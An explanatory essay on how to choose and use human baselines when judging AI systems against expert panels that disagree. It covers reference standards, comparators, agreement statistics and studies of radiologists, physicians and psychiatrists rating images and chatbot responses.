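# Choosing the human baseline for judging AI when experts disagree

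## What a human baseline is and the three jobs it does

A human baseline is any human performance or judgment that people measure an AI system against. Evaluators rely on one whenever they report that a program reads scans as well as doctors or predicts events better than forecasters. Their conclusion depends on which people they chose and what they asked those people to do.

Suppose an AI program reports an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray. Five radiologists, doctors who specialise in reading medical images, examine the same X-ray separately. Three see an enlarged heart and two see a normal one, perhaps because they use different cutoffs for "enlarged". Someone must still decide whether the program was right. Such splits are common. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) had radiologists read 500 X-rays from Stanford Hospital, and five of the radiologists supplied the answers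 for scoring an AI. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used those readings to count the X-rays on which the five had split three to two over an enlarged heart, and found 142.

### Reference standard, comparator, acceptability threshold

If the evaluator sides with the majority, the five radiologists have supplied the *reference standard*, which is the set of answers an evaluator treats as correct when scoring an AI system. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (Mermel, 2021) gives the usual medical definition, the best available method of establishing whether the patient has the condition. By this definition, a chest specialist is preferable to a general radiologist for judging the heart, and a doctor who has the patient's ultrasound scan is preferable to one who has only the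 X-ray.

A hospital deciding whether to buy the program wants to know instead how the program compares with the hospital's own staff. For that it needs a *comparator*, meaning people whose scores on the same task it can compare with the program's. The right people might be the general radiologists on the night shift, or the emergency doctors who read X-rays when no radiologist is awake. Chest specialists with unlimited time would be a poor choice, however good their answers. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, a 2018 test of the program CheXNeXt, used three chest specialists to set the answers by majority vote and nine other radiologists as the comparator.

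Neither group can say whether the program is good enough. That takes an *acceptability threshold*, the level or range of human conduct that an AI decision must reach. Suppose the program gives the reference answer on 85% of X-rays and the night-shift doctors do so on 83%. Whether 85% is enough depends on how much a missed diagnosis harms the patient, and on whether a specialist or nobody would otherwise read the X-ray. Regulators, hospital managers and patients all have some claim to set this threshold, whether or not they can read X-rays. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US medical regulator on software that marks suspicious areas for a doctor to check, makes improvement the threshold, so the manufacturer must show that doctors perform better with the device. A program weaker than every radiologist could in principle pass if it caught what they overlooked,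 while a stronger one could fail because doctors ignored its marks.

Even the choice of whom to compare AI with leaves wide room for disagreement. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, proposed comparing general-purpose AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. These adults are the reference population, the group the sample should represent. A system that scores above the sample's median outscores at least half of the people in it, and one at the 99th percentile outscores nearly all of them. Burnell and colleagues did not require a system to match the best person in the sample, because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

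*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, uses the best human attempt at each task as its expert baseline. It recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience and had at least two of them attempt each task. A baseline set this way can be higher than the average score of every expert who contributed to it. If one expert scores 90 and 50 on two tasks and another scores 50 and 90, each averages 70, but the baseline averages 90. An AI system averaging 80 would then fall below the expert baseline even though it outperformed both experts on average.

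Usage in the field is looser than these definitions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, uses "human baseline" to mean only the comparator. Developers who follow it state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them. Readers need the same details about the people who set the answers.

### When one group does two jobs

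Suppose the hospital also wants to grade one of the three radiologists who saw an enlarged heart. If the panel's majority is used as the correct answer, that radiologist was right. But the other four radiologists are split two to two, so the radiologist's own vote decided the answer used to grade it.

Scoring people against the majority of a panel that includes them can inflate their scores considerably. If five doctors each tossed a coin for every X-ray, each would agree with their own panel's majority 69% of the time, because a doctor needs only two or more of the other four coins to match theirs, which happens in 11 of 16 possible outcomes. The same doctor would agree with the majority of five other coin-tossers 50% of the time.

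This problem, which methodologists call incorporation bias, arises when the test under study forms part of the reference standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that it inflates sensitivity (the share of real cases that a test finds) and specificity (the share of healthy cases that it clears). It can benefit an AI system as easily as a doctor. The commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticises a study of animal X-rays in which the AI's output counted towards the majority opinion that defined the correct answer.

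The cleanest remedy is to use different people for the reference standard and the comparator. Irvin and colleagues at Stanford had eight radiologists read each test X-ray, took the majority of five as the reference standard and used the other three as the comparator. The FDA likewise advises against using the clinicians who establish the answers as readers in the performance test. The separation at Stanford was incomplete, however, because three of the five had earlier labelled the X-rays on which the team chose its final model. The team had therefore picked the program partly for its agreement with people who would later judge it. This gave the program an advantage, probably a modest one, over the three comparator radiologists.

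When few experts are available, an evaluator can instead score each one against the rest. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, had three retina specialists grade 6,904 photographs of the eye, and scored each specialist against the answer on which the other two agreed. This keeps a specialist's own grade from influencing the answer they are scored against. But it also excludes every photograph on which the other two disagreed, between 6.1% and 11.6% of them for age-related macular degeneration, and those are likely to be the hard ones. As a result, each specialist is scored on a slightly different set of photographs.

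If the comparator is also used as the threshold, a program can pass without anyone having shown that its error rate is tolerable. For example, if the night-shift doctors miss a third of enlarged hearts, a program that also misses a third matches them and passes.

### Measures of agreement and accuracy

A handful of statistics recur in this field, and most of them fit on one small example. Two radiologists, A and B, each read the same 100 X-rays for an enlarged heart:

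| | B: enlarged | B: normal |
|---|---|---|
| A: enlarged | 5 | 5 |
| A: normal | 5 | 85 |

*Percentage agreement* is the share of cases on which the two radiologists gave the same answer. Here they agreed on 5 plus 85 of the 100 cases, or 90%. This figure overstates their agreement because both call nine hearts in ten normal, so they would often agree even if neither looked at the picture.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If A and B each said "enlarged" at random 10% of the time, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of X-rays. Kappa is their agreement beyond chance divided by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible, which here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The value depends heavily on how common the finding is. If both radiologists had called half the hearts enlarged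 and still disagreed on ten X-rays, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of the raters' actual disagreement to the disagreement expected if all their ratings were shuffled at random among the cases. A and B disagreed on 10% of X-rays and shuffling would produce about 18%, so alpha is 0.45. An alpha below 0 means that the raters disagreed more than chance would predict. Alpha works with any number of raters, with missing ratings and with numerical scales. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) used it because a different mix of radiologists had read each X-ray. Findings in that study with an alpha of about 0.3 still had raw agreement above 70%, so the two figures can give very different impressions of the same panel.

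Some judgments are numbers, such as the width of the heart as a percentage of the width of the chest. For these, researchers often measure agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases. Suppose patients' heart widths have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and radiologists' readings of any one X-ray have a standard deviation of 2. The variances are 36 and 4, so the intraclass correlation is 36 / (36 + 4) = 0.90. If the patients' heart widths had a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same radiologists, reading just as consistently, would get 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.50. In *The Performance of a Deep Learning-Based Automatic Measurement Model*, two chest radiologists who measured this ratio reached 0.972. That figure depends on how much heart widths varied in the sample as well as on how consistently the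 radiologists measured them.

The statistics so far treat raters as equals. *F1* needs a reference standard, and it is useful when the finding is rare. It combines precision (the share of the reader's "enlarged" calls that are correct) with recall, which is another name for sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Elangovan and colleagues give the example of a reader who matches the panel's majority answer 90% of the time when 10% of cases are positive. Out of 100 X-rays, this reader finds 9 of the 10 enlarged hearts and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 normal ones. Recall is 0.90, precision is 9 / 18 = 0.50, and F1 is 0.64. If half the cases were positive, the same reader would have an F1 of 0.90. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the finding was and what a competent human scored on the same set.

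The *Brier score* measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that does not scores 0.04 and 0.09, an average of 0.065. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If an event truly has a 70% chance, a forecaster who states 70% can expect a score of 0.21, while one who rounds up to 100% can expect 0.30.

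### What could settle the answer

The Brier score in this form requires a yes-or-no fact, which a panel cannot supply. Whether such a fact is available depends on the question, and a single X-ray can raise several questions.

When *a later event or test settles the question*, the evaluator can find out whether even a unanimous panel was wrong. An ultrasound scan, for example, can show whether this patient's heart is enlarged, whatever the five radiologists thought. The FDA's list of possible bases for a reference standard includes another device, a biopsy or laboratory test, and a later examination, as well as clinicians' own readings. The choice among them can greatly change an AI system's score. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026), a review of AI tools that look for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots,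 reports that one commercial platform had a sensitivity of 92.3% against people who had read the same images and 47.9% against blinded readings of three-dimensional scans. In human cadavers, the scans themselves revealed only 89% of the disease that tissue samples confirmed.

A radiologist must also decide whether a borderline heart shadow deserves the words "mildly enlarged" in the report. Only expert opinion can settle that, because the question is how a competent reader would describe the image. Many questions of fact also end up depending on expert opinion because nobody ran the test that would settle them. Duggan and colleagues had two panels discuss an X-ray on which some readers had seen a collapsed lung. One panel decided the lung was collapsed, the other decided it was not, and the study had no outside test to show which was right. Mermel argues that evaluators should stop writing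 "accuracy" and report agreement with whoever supplied the answers, unless the human answers come from an accepted gold standard or from a proxy that tracks the patient's outcome closely. Alkhattab and Bokhary note that the group behind CLAIM, a reporting checklist for AI in medical imaging, replaced the term "ground truth" with "reference standard" because a label that someone has assigned is itself uncertain.

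Two doctors may agree that the chance of an enlarged heart is 60% and still disagree about whether to send the patient for a further scan, because one gives more weight to a missed illness and the other to cost and needless worry. Their disagreement is about values, so neither an ultrasound nor a better radiologist would settle it. *GAIN* (2026) collected human decisions on questions with a similar element of judgment. For each of 1,200 scenarios in which a norm fits the situation imperfectly, seven crowdworkers with work experience chose whether to comply with the norm, deviate from it or escalate the matter. Their 8,400 decisions record what working adults would do, so they are a usable comparator. Treating four votes out of seven as the correct answer would make those adults a reference standard, which the votes alone cannot justify. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 crowdworkers rate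 AI assistants' replies but used the ratings only to measure agreement, stating that crowdworkers are not a source of ground truth on how an assistant should behave.

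## Why experts disagree

When five radiologists split three to two on whether an X-ray shows an enlarged heart, two of them may have misread it, or all five may have read it correctly but applied different cutoffs for what counts as enlarged. An evaluator needs to know which, because extra readers would help only with misreadings.

### Four sources of disagreement

Experts sometimes disagree because one of them makes a mistake or is less skilled. A tired radiologist may overlook part of the heart's outline, or a trainee may mistake fat around the heart for the heart itself. Using better-qualified readers, adding more readers, or having the images read again will remove many of these errors from a reference standard. But if doctors make such errors in ordinary work, removing them from the comparator would mean comparing the AI with doctors who are more accurate than the ones patients see.

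Equally skilled readers can disagree because they lack information. A heart looks larger on an X-ray when the patient is lying down, so two radiologists who do not know the patient's position may make different assumptions about it and reach different answers. The evaluator can give the missing detail to the people who set the reference standard. The comparator should normally have the same information as the AI, and if neither has enough, the best answer may be to ask for more.

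Experts also disagree because some questions in their field are unsettled. Two cardiologists with a patient's complete record may disagree about whether a drug would help because no trial has tested it on similar people. An evaluator who accepts only one reference answer would mark the AI wrong for taking the other side of an open question. The evaluator could instead accept both answers, or use a soft label, which records the share of experts who gave each one.

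Finally, experts can hold different values or come from different schools of practice. A *contested norm* is a standard of good conduct on which competent experts disagree even when they agree on the facts, such as how readily to send a patient for a further scan. Recruiting more doctors would show more precisely how many hold each view, but not which view an AI should follow. Anyone who uses a panel of these experts as a baseline has to say whose standard it represents.

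These sources of disagreement can combine. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) took conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how AI handles health questions, deleted the second half of the user's last message and had AI models reply. Two clinicians then judged the same 50 replies. One judged 52% of them appropriately cautious about what was missing, and the other judged 70% appropriately cautious. On the 28 replies where Afrasyab judged that the cut had removed clinically relevant facts, the figures were 46% and 68%. The same facts were missing for both clinicians, but they seem to have required different amounts of caution.

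### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) sort variation in judgment by its statistical form rather than its cause. *Level noise* is the difference between people's average judgments, as when one judge gives longer sentences for bank robbery than another. *Pattern noise* is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. Two insurance underwriters who charge the same on average may still price one policy very differently. *Occasion noise* is one person's inconsistency, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days. These examples are based on *How noisy is your company*, a strategy+business article about the book.

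Suppose judge A gives a first offender 4 years and a repeat offender 8, while judge B gives them 3 and 5. A averages 6 years and B averages 4, so their levels differ by 2 years. But the gap is 1 year for the first offender and 3 for the repeat offender, and that unevenness is pattern noise. If A would have given the first offender 5 years on another day, some of what looks like pattern noise is occasion noise.

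Level and pattern noise can come from any of the four sources. Judge A may know less about reoffending than Judge B, or may believe that repeat offenders deserve more punishment. Occasion noise, by contrast, usually comes from slips, because a judge's skill, information and values rarely change between Monday and Wednesday.

### What divided HealthBench's physicians

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) applied this taxonomy to 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. For each judgment, a physician read a conversation and an AI response and decided whether the response met a stated criterion, such as seeking missing context or referring an emergency. The judgments covered 29,511 response-criterion pairs, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

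Borgohain and Mariathas then measured what accounted for the variation in these yes-or-no grades. Which physician graded the response explained 2.4% of it, and which of the 34 criteria was applied explained 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%. The physicians' share is level noise, and it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in their pass rates. Dismissing the harshest and most lenient graders would therefore do little to reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the share of split cases fell by 0.06 percentage points.

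They interpret the 81.8% as pattern and occasion noise together, but that overstates the noise. Their model has no term for the individual case, so the 81.8% also includes real differences in quality, the kind that lead every physician to pass one response and fail another. Their figures allow a rough correction. Two physicians who graded the same case differed about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no grades, the variance within cases is half that rate, or 0.11, and the total variance was 0.18. Disagreement over the same case thus makes up about 61% of the variation, or 59% after removing differences in the physicians' general leniency. The other 23 points of the 81.8% are differences between cases on which the physicians agreed.

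The study's most useful result is that graders disagreed more often when conversations were missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas compared 8,526 cases from HealthBench conversations that physicians had tagged, in a separate exercise, by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders split on 13.2% of cases where the conversation contained no uncertainty. They split on 28.0% where it lacked context or used ambiguous wording, making the odds of a split 2.55 times as high. Where the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, they split on 13.4%, practically the same as with no uncertainty.

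The tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in whether graders split. Still, if missing context and unclear wording caused the whole gap, fixing them would cut the split rate across these conversations by almost a third, from about 19% to 13%. It is uncertain whether they did, because the criteria on seeking context, which drew more splits than any other group (30.0%), may apply mainly to conversations that lack context. Some physicians may have been disagreeing about how many questions a chatbot should ask, regardless of the facts they had.

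The result on medical ambiguity is also easy to overinterpret, because the physicians were grading responses. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a response was right to call the evidence unsettled. Borderline cases do divide experts who must make the diagnosis themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite breast biopsy research in which pathologists' concordance was 75.3% overall but 48% for atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer).

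In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. When two graders disagree, nobody can tell which answer most physicians would give or how evenly the profession is divided. Their agreement is also weak evidence, because if 30% of all physicians would fail a response, two graders chosen at random would still agree about it 58% of the time. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data cannot separate pattern noise from occasion noise. Occasion noise could be large. In another study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-read biopsies with atypia repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

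### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) attribute disagreement mainly to the experts' differing philosophies of care. They had three psychiatrists rate 360 responses that four AI models wrote to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes on calibration, practising on sample responses and discussing where their scores differed. Each then scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm.

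The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087, for how well a response set boundaries and disclosed its limits, to 0.295, for active listening. Researchers conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor. But as with the heart widths, this statistic falls when the items are alike, and the responses may have been alike because capable models wrote them all. The disagreement looks milder in points, since a typical score was about half a point from the three psychiatrists' average.

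Jafari and colleagues report that psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide, hallucinations and self-harm, where scores differed from the mean by an average of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.57 points respectively. The average for attention-deficit disorder was 0.46. The psychiatrists therefore disagreed most where a bad reply could do the most damage, though the difference between topics was modest.

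On boundaries, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which means the psychiatrists agreed less than would be expected by chance. Alpha can be negative when raters use different parts of the scale, even if they don't rank the responses in opposite orders. If two raters always gave 4 and a third always gave 2, alpha would be about −0.5, although each rater was perfectly consistent. The psychiatrists' ratings showed a similar pattern. The psychiatrist labeled Rater C in the study gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 to which Rater A gave a 4.

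In interviews after the scoring, the psychiatrists described three different approaches:

- Rater A asked first whether a response could hurt someone and generally passed those that could not.
- Rater B asked whether a person in distress would keep talking and go on to seek help, so a safe but cold reply counted as a failure.
- Rater C stressed cultural context. Because a chatbot cannot know a user's circumstances, Rater C gave high marks for boundaries only if it reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional.

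Rater A thought a response was adequate if it suggested professional help and did not present itself as therapy. The other psychiatrist disagreed, and both positions are defensible. Averaging their scores of 4 and 2 produces a 3, which neither would have given.

Jafari and colleagues overstate the evidence that one coherent outlook lay behind all of a rater's scores. Rater C gave the highest scores on the two harm scales, where a 5 means that no harm is foreseeable. If Rater C used the scales as printed, Rater C saw the least danger of the three raters. Jafari and colleagues instead take the high scores to mean that Rater C saw more danger, in keeping with strict marking elsewhere.

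### Would more calibration have helped?

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would have resolved these differences. They argue that longer discussion might produce conformity instead of independent judgment, and that the differences they found in interviews were principled rather than misunderstandings. They also argue that discussion can uncover a correct answer only if one exists, and quote Rater B: "There's no blood test for a good response." In their limitations, they concede that further calibration might address some of the differences.

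Three raters and one rubric are not enough to support the stronger claim. Only one rater represented each approach, so nobody knows whether another safety-first psychiatrist would have scored like Rater A. The rubric may also have caused some of the disagreement. Its boundaries scale combines two questions, whether a response discloses its limits and whether it oversteps them. A 2 means the response has no disclaimer and strays into diagnosis or treatment plans, while a 4 means it states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. A response that recommends a professional, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. Rater C could reasonably give it a 2 and Rater A a 4. If the psychiatrists had answered the two questions separately, they might have agreed on both.

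Experience with VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots handle users at risk of suicide, suggests that better rubrics and training can greatly reduce disagreement. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early trial in which 15 clinicians had limited training and a rubric with unclear response options. Pairs of clinicians gave the same conversation different ratings 57% of the time. The developers then revised the rubric and trained the raters more intensively. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 new conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. Alpha was 0.77, and pairs differed in 229 of 1,350 comparisons, or 17%. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports that narrower questions and a step-by-step structure in the rubric also helped AI judges reach agreement of at least 0.77 with human experts.

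The two trials used different clinicians and conversations, so the improvement doesn't show exactly how much calibration helped. All six clinicians in the later trial worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and they received feedback between batches. In their most common remaining disagreement, one clinician called a chatbot's conduct best practice and another called it potentially very harmful.

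Some of the agreement came from settling a question of values in advance. The VERA-MH rubric marks a chatbot down if it fails to tell or remind users that it is an AI, the point on which Raters A and C disagreed. Clinicians can agree that a chatbot broke this rule and still disagree about whether the rule is good. Jafari and colleagues were therefore probably too pessimistic about raising agreement, but they were right that experts can agree on scores without agreeing on what good care requires.

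### Why the two studies seem to conflict

Missing information appears to explain much of the disagreement among physicians in HealthBench, while the psychiatrists, judging by their interviews, disagreed because they held different values. Much of this contrast comes from what each team could observe. Borgohain and Mariathas had tags for missing context and medical ambiguity, but no record of what the physicians valued. Jafari and colleagues asked the psychiatrists about their approaches but never varied the information they received.

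Each study also contains signs of the other's explanation. Rater B complained of having to imagine who was receiving a response, and said a colleague might imagine someone else. Rater C, who insisted on disclosure, also reasoned from how little a chatbot knows about its user. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for physicians differing in how strictly they applied each HealthBench criterion, the share of variation due to the criterion alone halved. This suggests that about 8% of the variation came from physicians who were strict on some criteria and lenient on others, roughly three times the share due to general leniency. Different schools of practice could produce that pattern, but so could different readings of the criteria's wording.

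The format of the questions and the choice of statistic make the gap between the physicians' and the psychiatrists' agreement look wider. HealthBench's physicians gave yes-or-no answers to specific criteria, while the psychiatrists gave five-point scores for broad qualities, which leaves more room for personal standards. The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but they passed 77% of responses, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their alpha works out at just under 0.4, which is a fairer comparison with the psychiatrists' intraclass correlation of 0.087. Mental health experts can also look fairly consistent when the question is simple. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a model's response was desirable, close to the raw figure for HealthBench.

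### Telling the sources apart

The most direct test for slips is to show experts some of the same cases again, weeks later and in a different order. If they contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, differences in values or schools of practice explain little of the disagreement. Neither study included this test. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, asked experts to re-rate business proposals after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one point. All three percentages are exact eighths, so the sample may have been very small.

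An evaluator can test whether missing information causes disagreement by giving the patient's history or a test result to only a randomly chosen half of the panel. If those experts disagree with each other less often than the rest, the difference shows how much disagreement the missing facts caused. The same experiment on HealthBench would show whether missing context caused the extra disagreement or just tended to occur with criteria that physicians find hard to apply.

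When consistent and well-informed experts still disagree, it helps to ask each of them to estimate the chance that a response will lead to harm, and then to say how high a chance would be acceptable. If their estimates differ, they disagree about facts, and later outcomes may settle the dispute. If their estimates are similar but their limits differ, they disagree about values.

Interviews can suggest explanations that none of these tests would reveal, but experts do not always describe their own reasoning accurately. Lin and colleagues modified an AI model to imitate each of nine experts. Adding an expert's stated criteria to the background information they had used made the model's predictions less accurate for seven of the nine. The editing method may have handled the extra text badly. Lin and colleagues also suggest that the experts may have been rationalising, since they wrote down their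 criteria after scoring.

Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their approach before they begin. An evaluator can then check whether that approach predicts their scores on new cases. Rater C's rule would be easy to test this way, because responses should score well on boundaries if they remind users they are talking to an AI, and badly otherwise.

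## What a divided or small panel can show about an AI

Even if evaluators cannot tell why a panel's experts disagreed, they can still work out how much the disagreement limits the scores of an AI and of any expert who takes the same test.

### The score a typical expert can expect

The *majority label* is the answer that most of a panel chose, and the *agreement rate* is the share of the panel that chose it. When three of five radiologists see an enlarged heart, the agreement rate is 60%. If those five are typical of their profession, a sixth radiologist has a 60% chance of matching the majority label, which the evaluator treats as correct. Over a whole test, a typical expert's expected accuracy is therefore the average agreement rate.

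Suppose five radiologists read 100 scans, agreeing unanimously on 60 and splitting three to two on the other 40. A new radiologist can expect to match the majority on all 60 unanimous scans and on 60% of the split ones, for a score of 84. An AI that matches the panel on every unanimous scan and guesses at random on the rest would average 80. Another AI matches the majority on 34 of the split scans but misses 10 of the unanimous ones, so it also scores 84.

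| | 60 unanimous scans | 40 split scans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical expert | 60 | 24 | 84 |
| AI that guesses on split scans | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| AI that misses clear scans | 50 | 34 | 84 |

The guessing AI has no skill on the difficult scans, yet it scores only four points below the expert. In a single test of this size, it would match or beat a typical expert about one time in five. The other AI matches the expert's total but makes ten mistakes that no panel member made. A hospital would want to know about those mistakes before buying the program.

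A typical expert can expect to score at most 84, but an AI can score higher. One that always predicted the majority's answer would score 100. Elangovan and colleagues cite work by Richie and colleagues in which models reached an F1 of 0.67 where humans reached 0.57. But a high score on split scans is hard to interpret. A typical expert would match 34 of the 40 less than once in a thousand tests, so the second AI was probably not just lucky. It may be unusually good at difficult scans, or it may have learned this particular panel's cutoff for "enlarged". An outside test such as an ultrasound could show which.

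### The binomial model

Elangovan and colleagues turn this reasoning into a formal model that treats each answer as the toss of a weighted coin. They make three assumptions:

- The reference answer is the majority label.
- A similarly trained expert chooses that label with a probability equal to the agreement rate.
- Experts answer independently of one another.

If the agreement rate is *p* on each of *N* cases, the expert's number of matches follows a binomial distribution with an average of *Np*. The chance of at least *r* matches is

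P(at least *r*) = Σ C(*N*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *k*), summed from *k* = *r* to *N*,

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of *N*. With 100 cases and an agreement rate of 60%, an expert has a 98% chance of scoring at least 50 but only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring at least 80. With an agreement rate of 90%, the chance of reaching 80 is 99%. Small tests are much less reliable. On ten cases, someone who tosses a coin for every answer has a 5% chance of getting at least eight right.

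The assumption about probability is the most fragile, because five people give only a rough estimate of how a whole profession would answer. The CheXpert X-rays allow a check, since the three comparator radiologists read the same films as the panel. Averaged over the findings, the three matched the panel's majority on 95% of unanimous films and 63% of films on which the panel split three to two. The model's predictions of 100% and 60% were fairly close, but the first was too high, probably because some doctors outside the panel would have dissented.

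Elangovan and colleagues also analysed about 200,000 German mammogram screenings, but these are a weaker test because no additional doctor had read the images. In place of an additional doctor's answer, they used a randomly chosen answer from the original doctors, which was certain to score 100% where those doctors agreed.

### What CheXpert shows when the scores are separated

For an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), the three radiologists had an average F1 of 0.68 on all 500 films, and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3 had 0.66. On the 162 films where the panel was unanimous, the radiologists had 0.70 and Gemini 3 had 0.35. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the overall scores hid how much weaker the model was.

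That conclusion rests on very few enlarged hearts. Only 6 of the 162 unanimous films showed one. The published figures imply that Gemini 3 found 4 of the 6 and wrongly flagged 13 of the 156 normal hearts. Those 13 false alarms pulled its F1 down to 0.35 because there were so few real cases. On the films that split three to two, Gemini 3 flagged about half of the hearts that the majority called normal, yet its F1 was 0.67 because the majority called half of the hearts in that group enlarged. The radiologists' lead in accuracy hardly changed, from 6 percentage points on all films to 7 on the unanimous ones.

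The results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, are more reliable. The panel was unanimous on 345 films, nearly half of which showed a device. On the unanimous films, the radiologists were right 98% of the time and Gemini 3 was right 72% of the time. On the 50 films that split three to two, the radiologists' accuracy fell to 67% and Gemini 3's to 62%, so the gap shrank from 26 points to 5. Gemini 3 was still clearly below expert level overall, at 72% against the radiologists' 93%. Split cases hide a system's weakness most when they make up a large part of the test, and here they made up a tenth.

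Errors in the reference answers make the gap between two readers look smaller than it is. Suppose a reader is right on a share *a* of yes-or-no questions, the reference answers are wrong on a share *e*, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. The reader matches the reference when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on a share *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*) of questions. The measured gap between two readers is therefore the true gap multiplied by (1 − 2*e*). A 20-point gap looks like 16 points if the reference is wrong on 10% of questions, and like 4 points if it is wrong on 40%.

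Plain accuracy can mislead on unanimous cases too. For edema, fluid in the lungs, Gemini 3 was right on 95% of unanimous films and the radiologists on 94%. But only 24 of those 308 films showed edema, and Gemini 3 found 11 of them (46%), while the radiologists found 79% on average.

### Reporting by level of agreement

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement when the overall score falls below 80%. They also want evaluators to state how many experts answered each case, how many cases fall in each level, and what share of those cases are positive. These details would have alerted readers to the six enlarged hearts.

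The 80% threshold is less convincing. Elangovan and colleagues support it by saying that someone tossing a coin has a 2% chance of reaching 80% on 30 cases, but their own formula gives 0.07%. More importantly, the breakdown is still needed when the overall score is high. The AI that missed ten clear scans scored 84, so this rule would not have required anyone to look further. An evaluator who has the panel's individual votes can produce the breakdown with almost no extra work, so it makes sense to do so every time.

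Counting only the unanimous cases would be a mistake. A majority of the CheXpert panel saw an enlarged heart on 151 films, but the panel was unanimous on only 6 of those. A test limited to unanimous films would discard 96% of the enlarged hearts and mostly measure whether an AI can recognise a normal heart. The discarded films would include many of the borderline cases for which a doctor might want a second opinion. Unanimous cases are good for catching blunders, but the evaluator still needs a way to judge the rest, such as a later test result or a score that credits more than one answer.

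### What disagreement proves about the experts

So far the panel's answers have served as the standard for everyone else, but disagreement also limits how accurate the panel itself can be. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, starts from the fact that two experts who disagree on a test cannot both be entirely right, while two who agree on everything could both be right every time or wrong every time.

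The rate at which two experts disagree sets a minimum for their average error rate. If they disagree on a share *d* of *N* cases, each with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong on each of those *dN* cases. They gave 2*N* answers between them, so their average error rate is at least *dN* / 2*N*, or *d*/2. Two radiologists who disagree on 20% of scans must be wrong at least 10% of the time on average, and they could be wrong far more often if they share mistakes.

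A larger panel can give a tighter bound. In the example of 100 scans, at least two of the five radiologists were wrong on each of the 40 split scans. That makes at least 80 errors in 500 answers, or 16%. The panel's members therefore cannot have averaged more than 84% accuracy, which is also the score a new expert can expect when judged against the panel.

If an AI differs from the reference on 16% of cases and the reference is wrong on 10%, the AI's true error rate could be anything from 6% to 26%. It would be 6% if the AI was right every time the reference was wrong, and 26% if it repeated all of the reference's errors and was also wrong wherever the two differed. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) suggests using raters' agreement as a rough guide to how misleading it is to treat a score against one, three or five raters as a score against the truth. Among the public datasets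 it lists, agreement ranges from a kappa of 0.09, barely better than chance, to 0.94.

Corrada-Emmanuel analyzes 25 comparisons in which a human panel and an AI model each judged which of two chatbot answers was better. The panel declared 10 ties and the model 3. Using only each grader's totals for the three possible verdicts, he calculates that no set of correct answers would make both graders more than 46% accurate on every type of verdict. He argues that anyone who publishes reference answers from experts who disagreed should also publish the highest accuracy that their disagreement allows.

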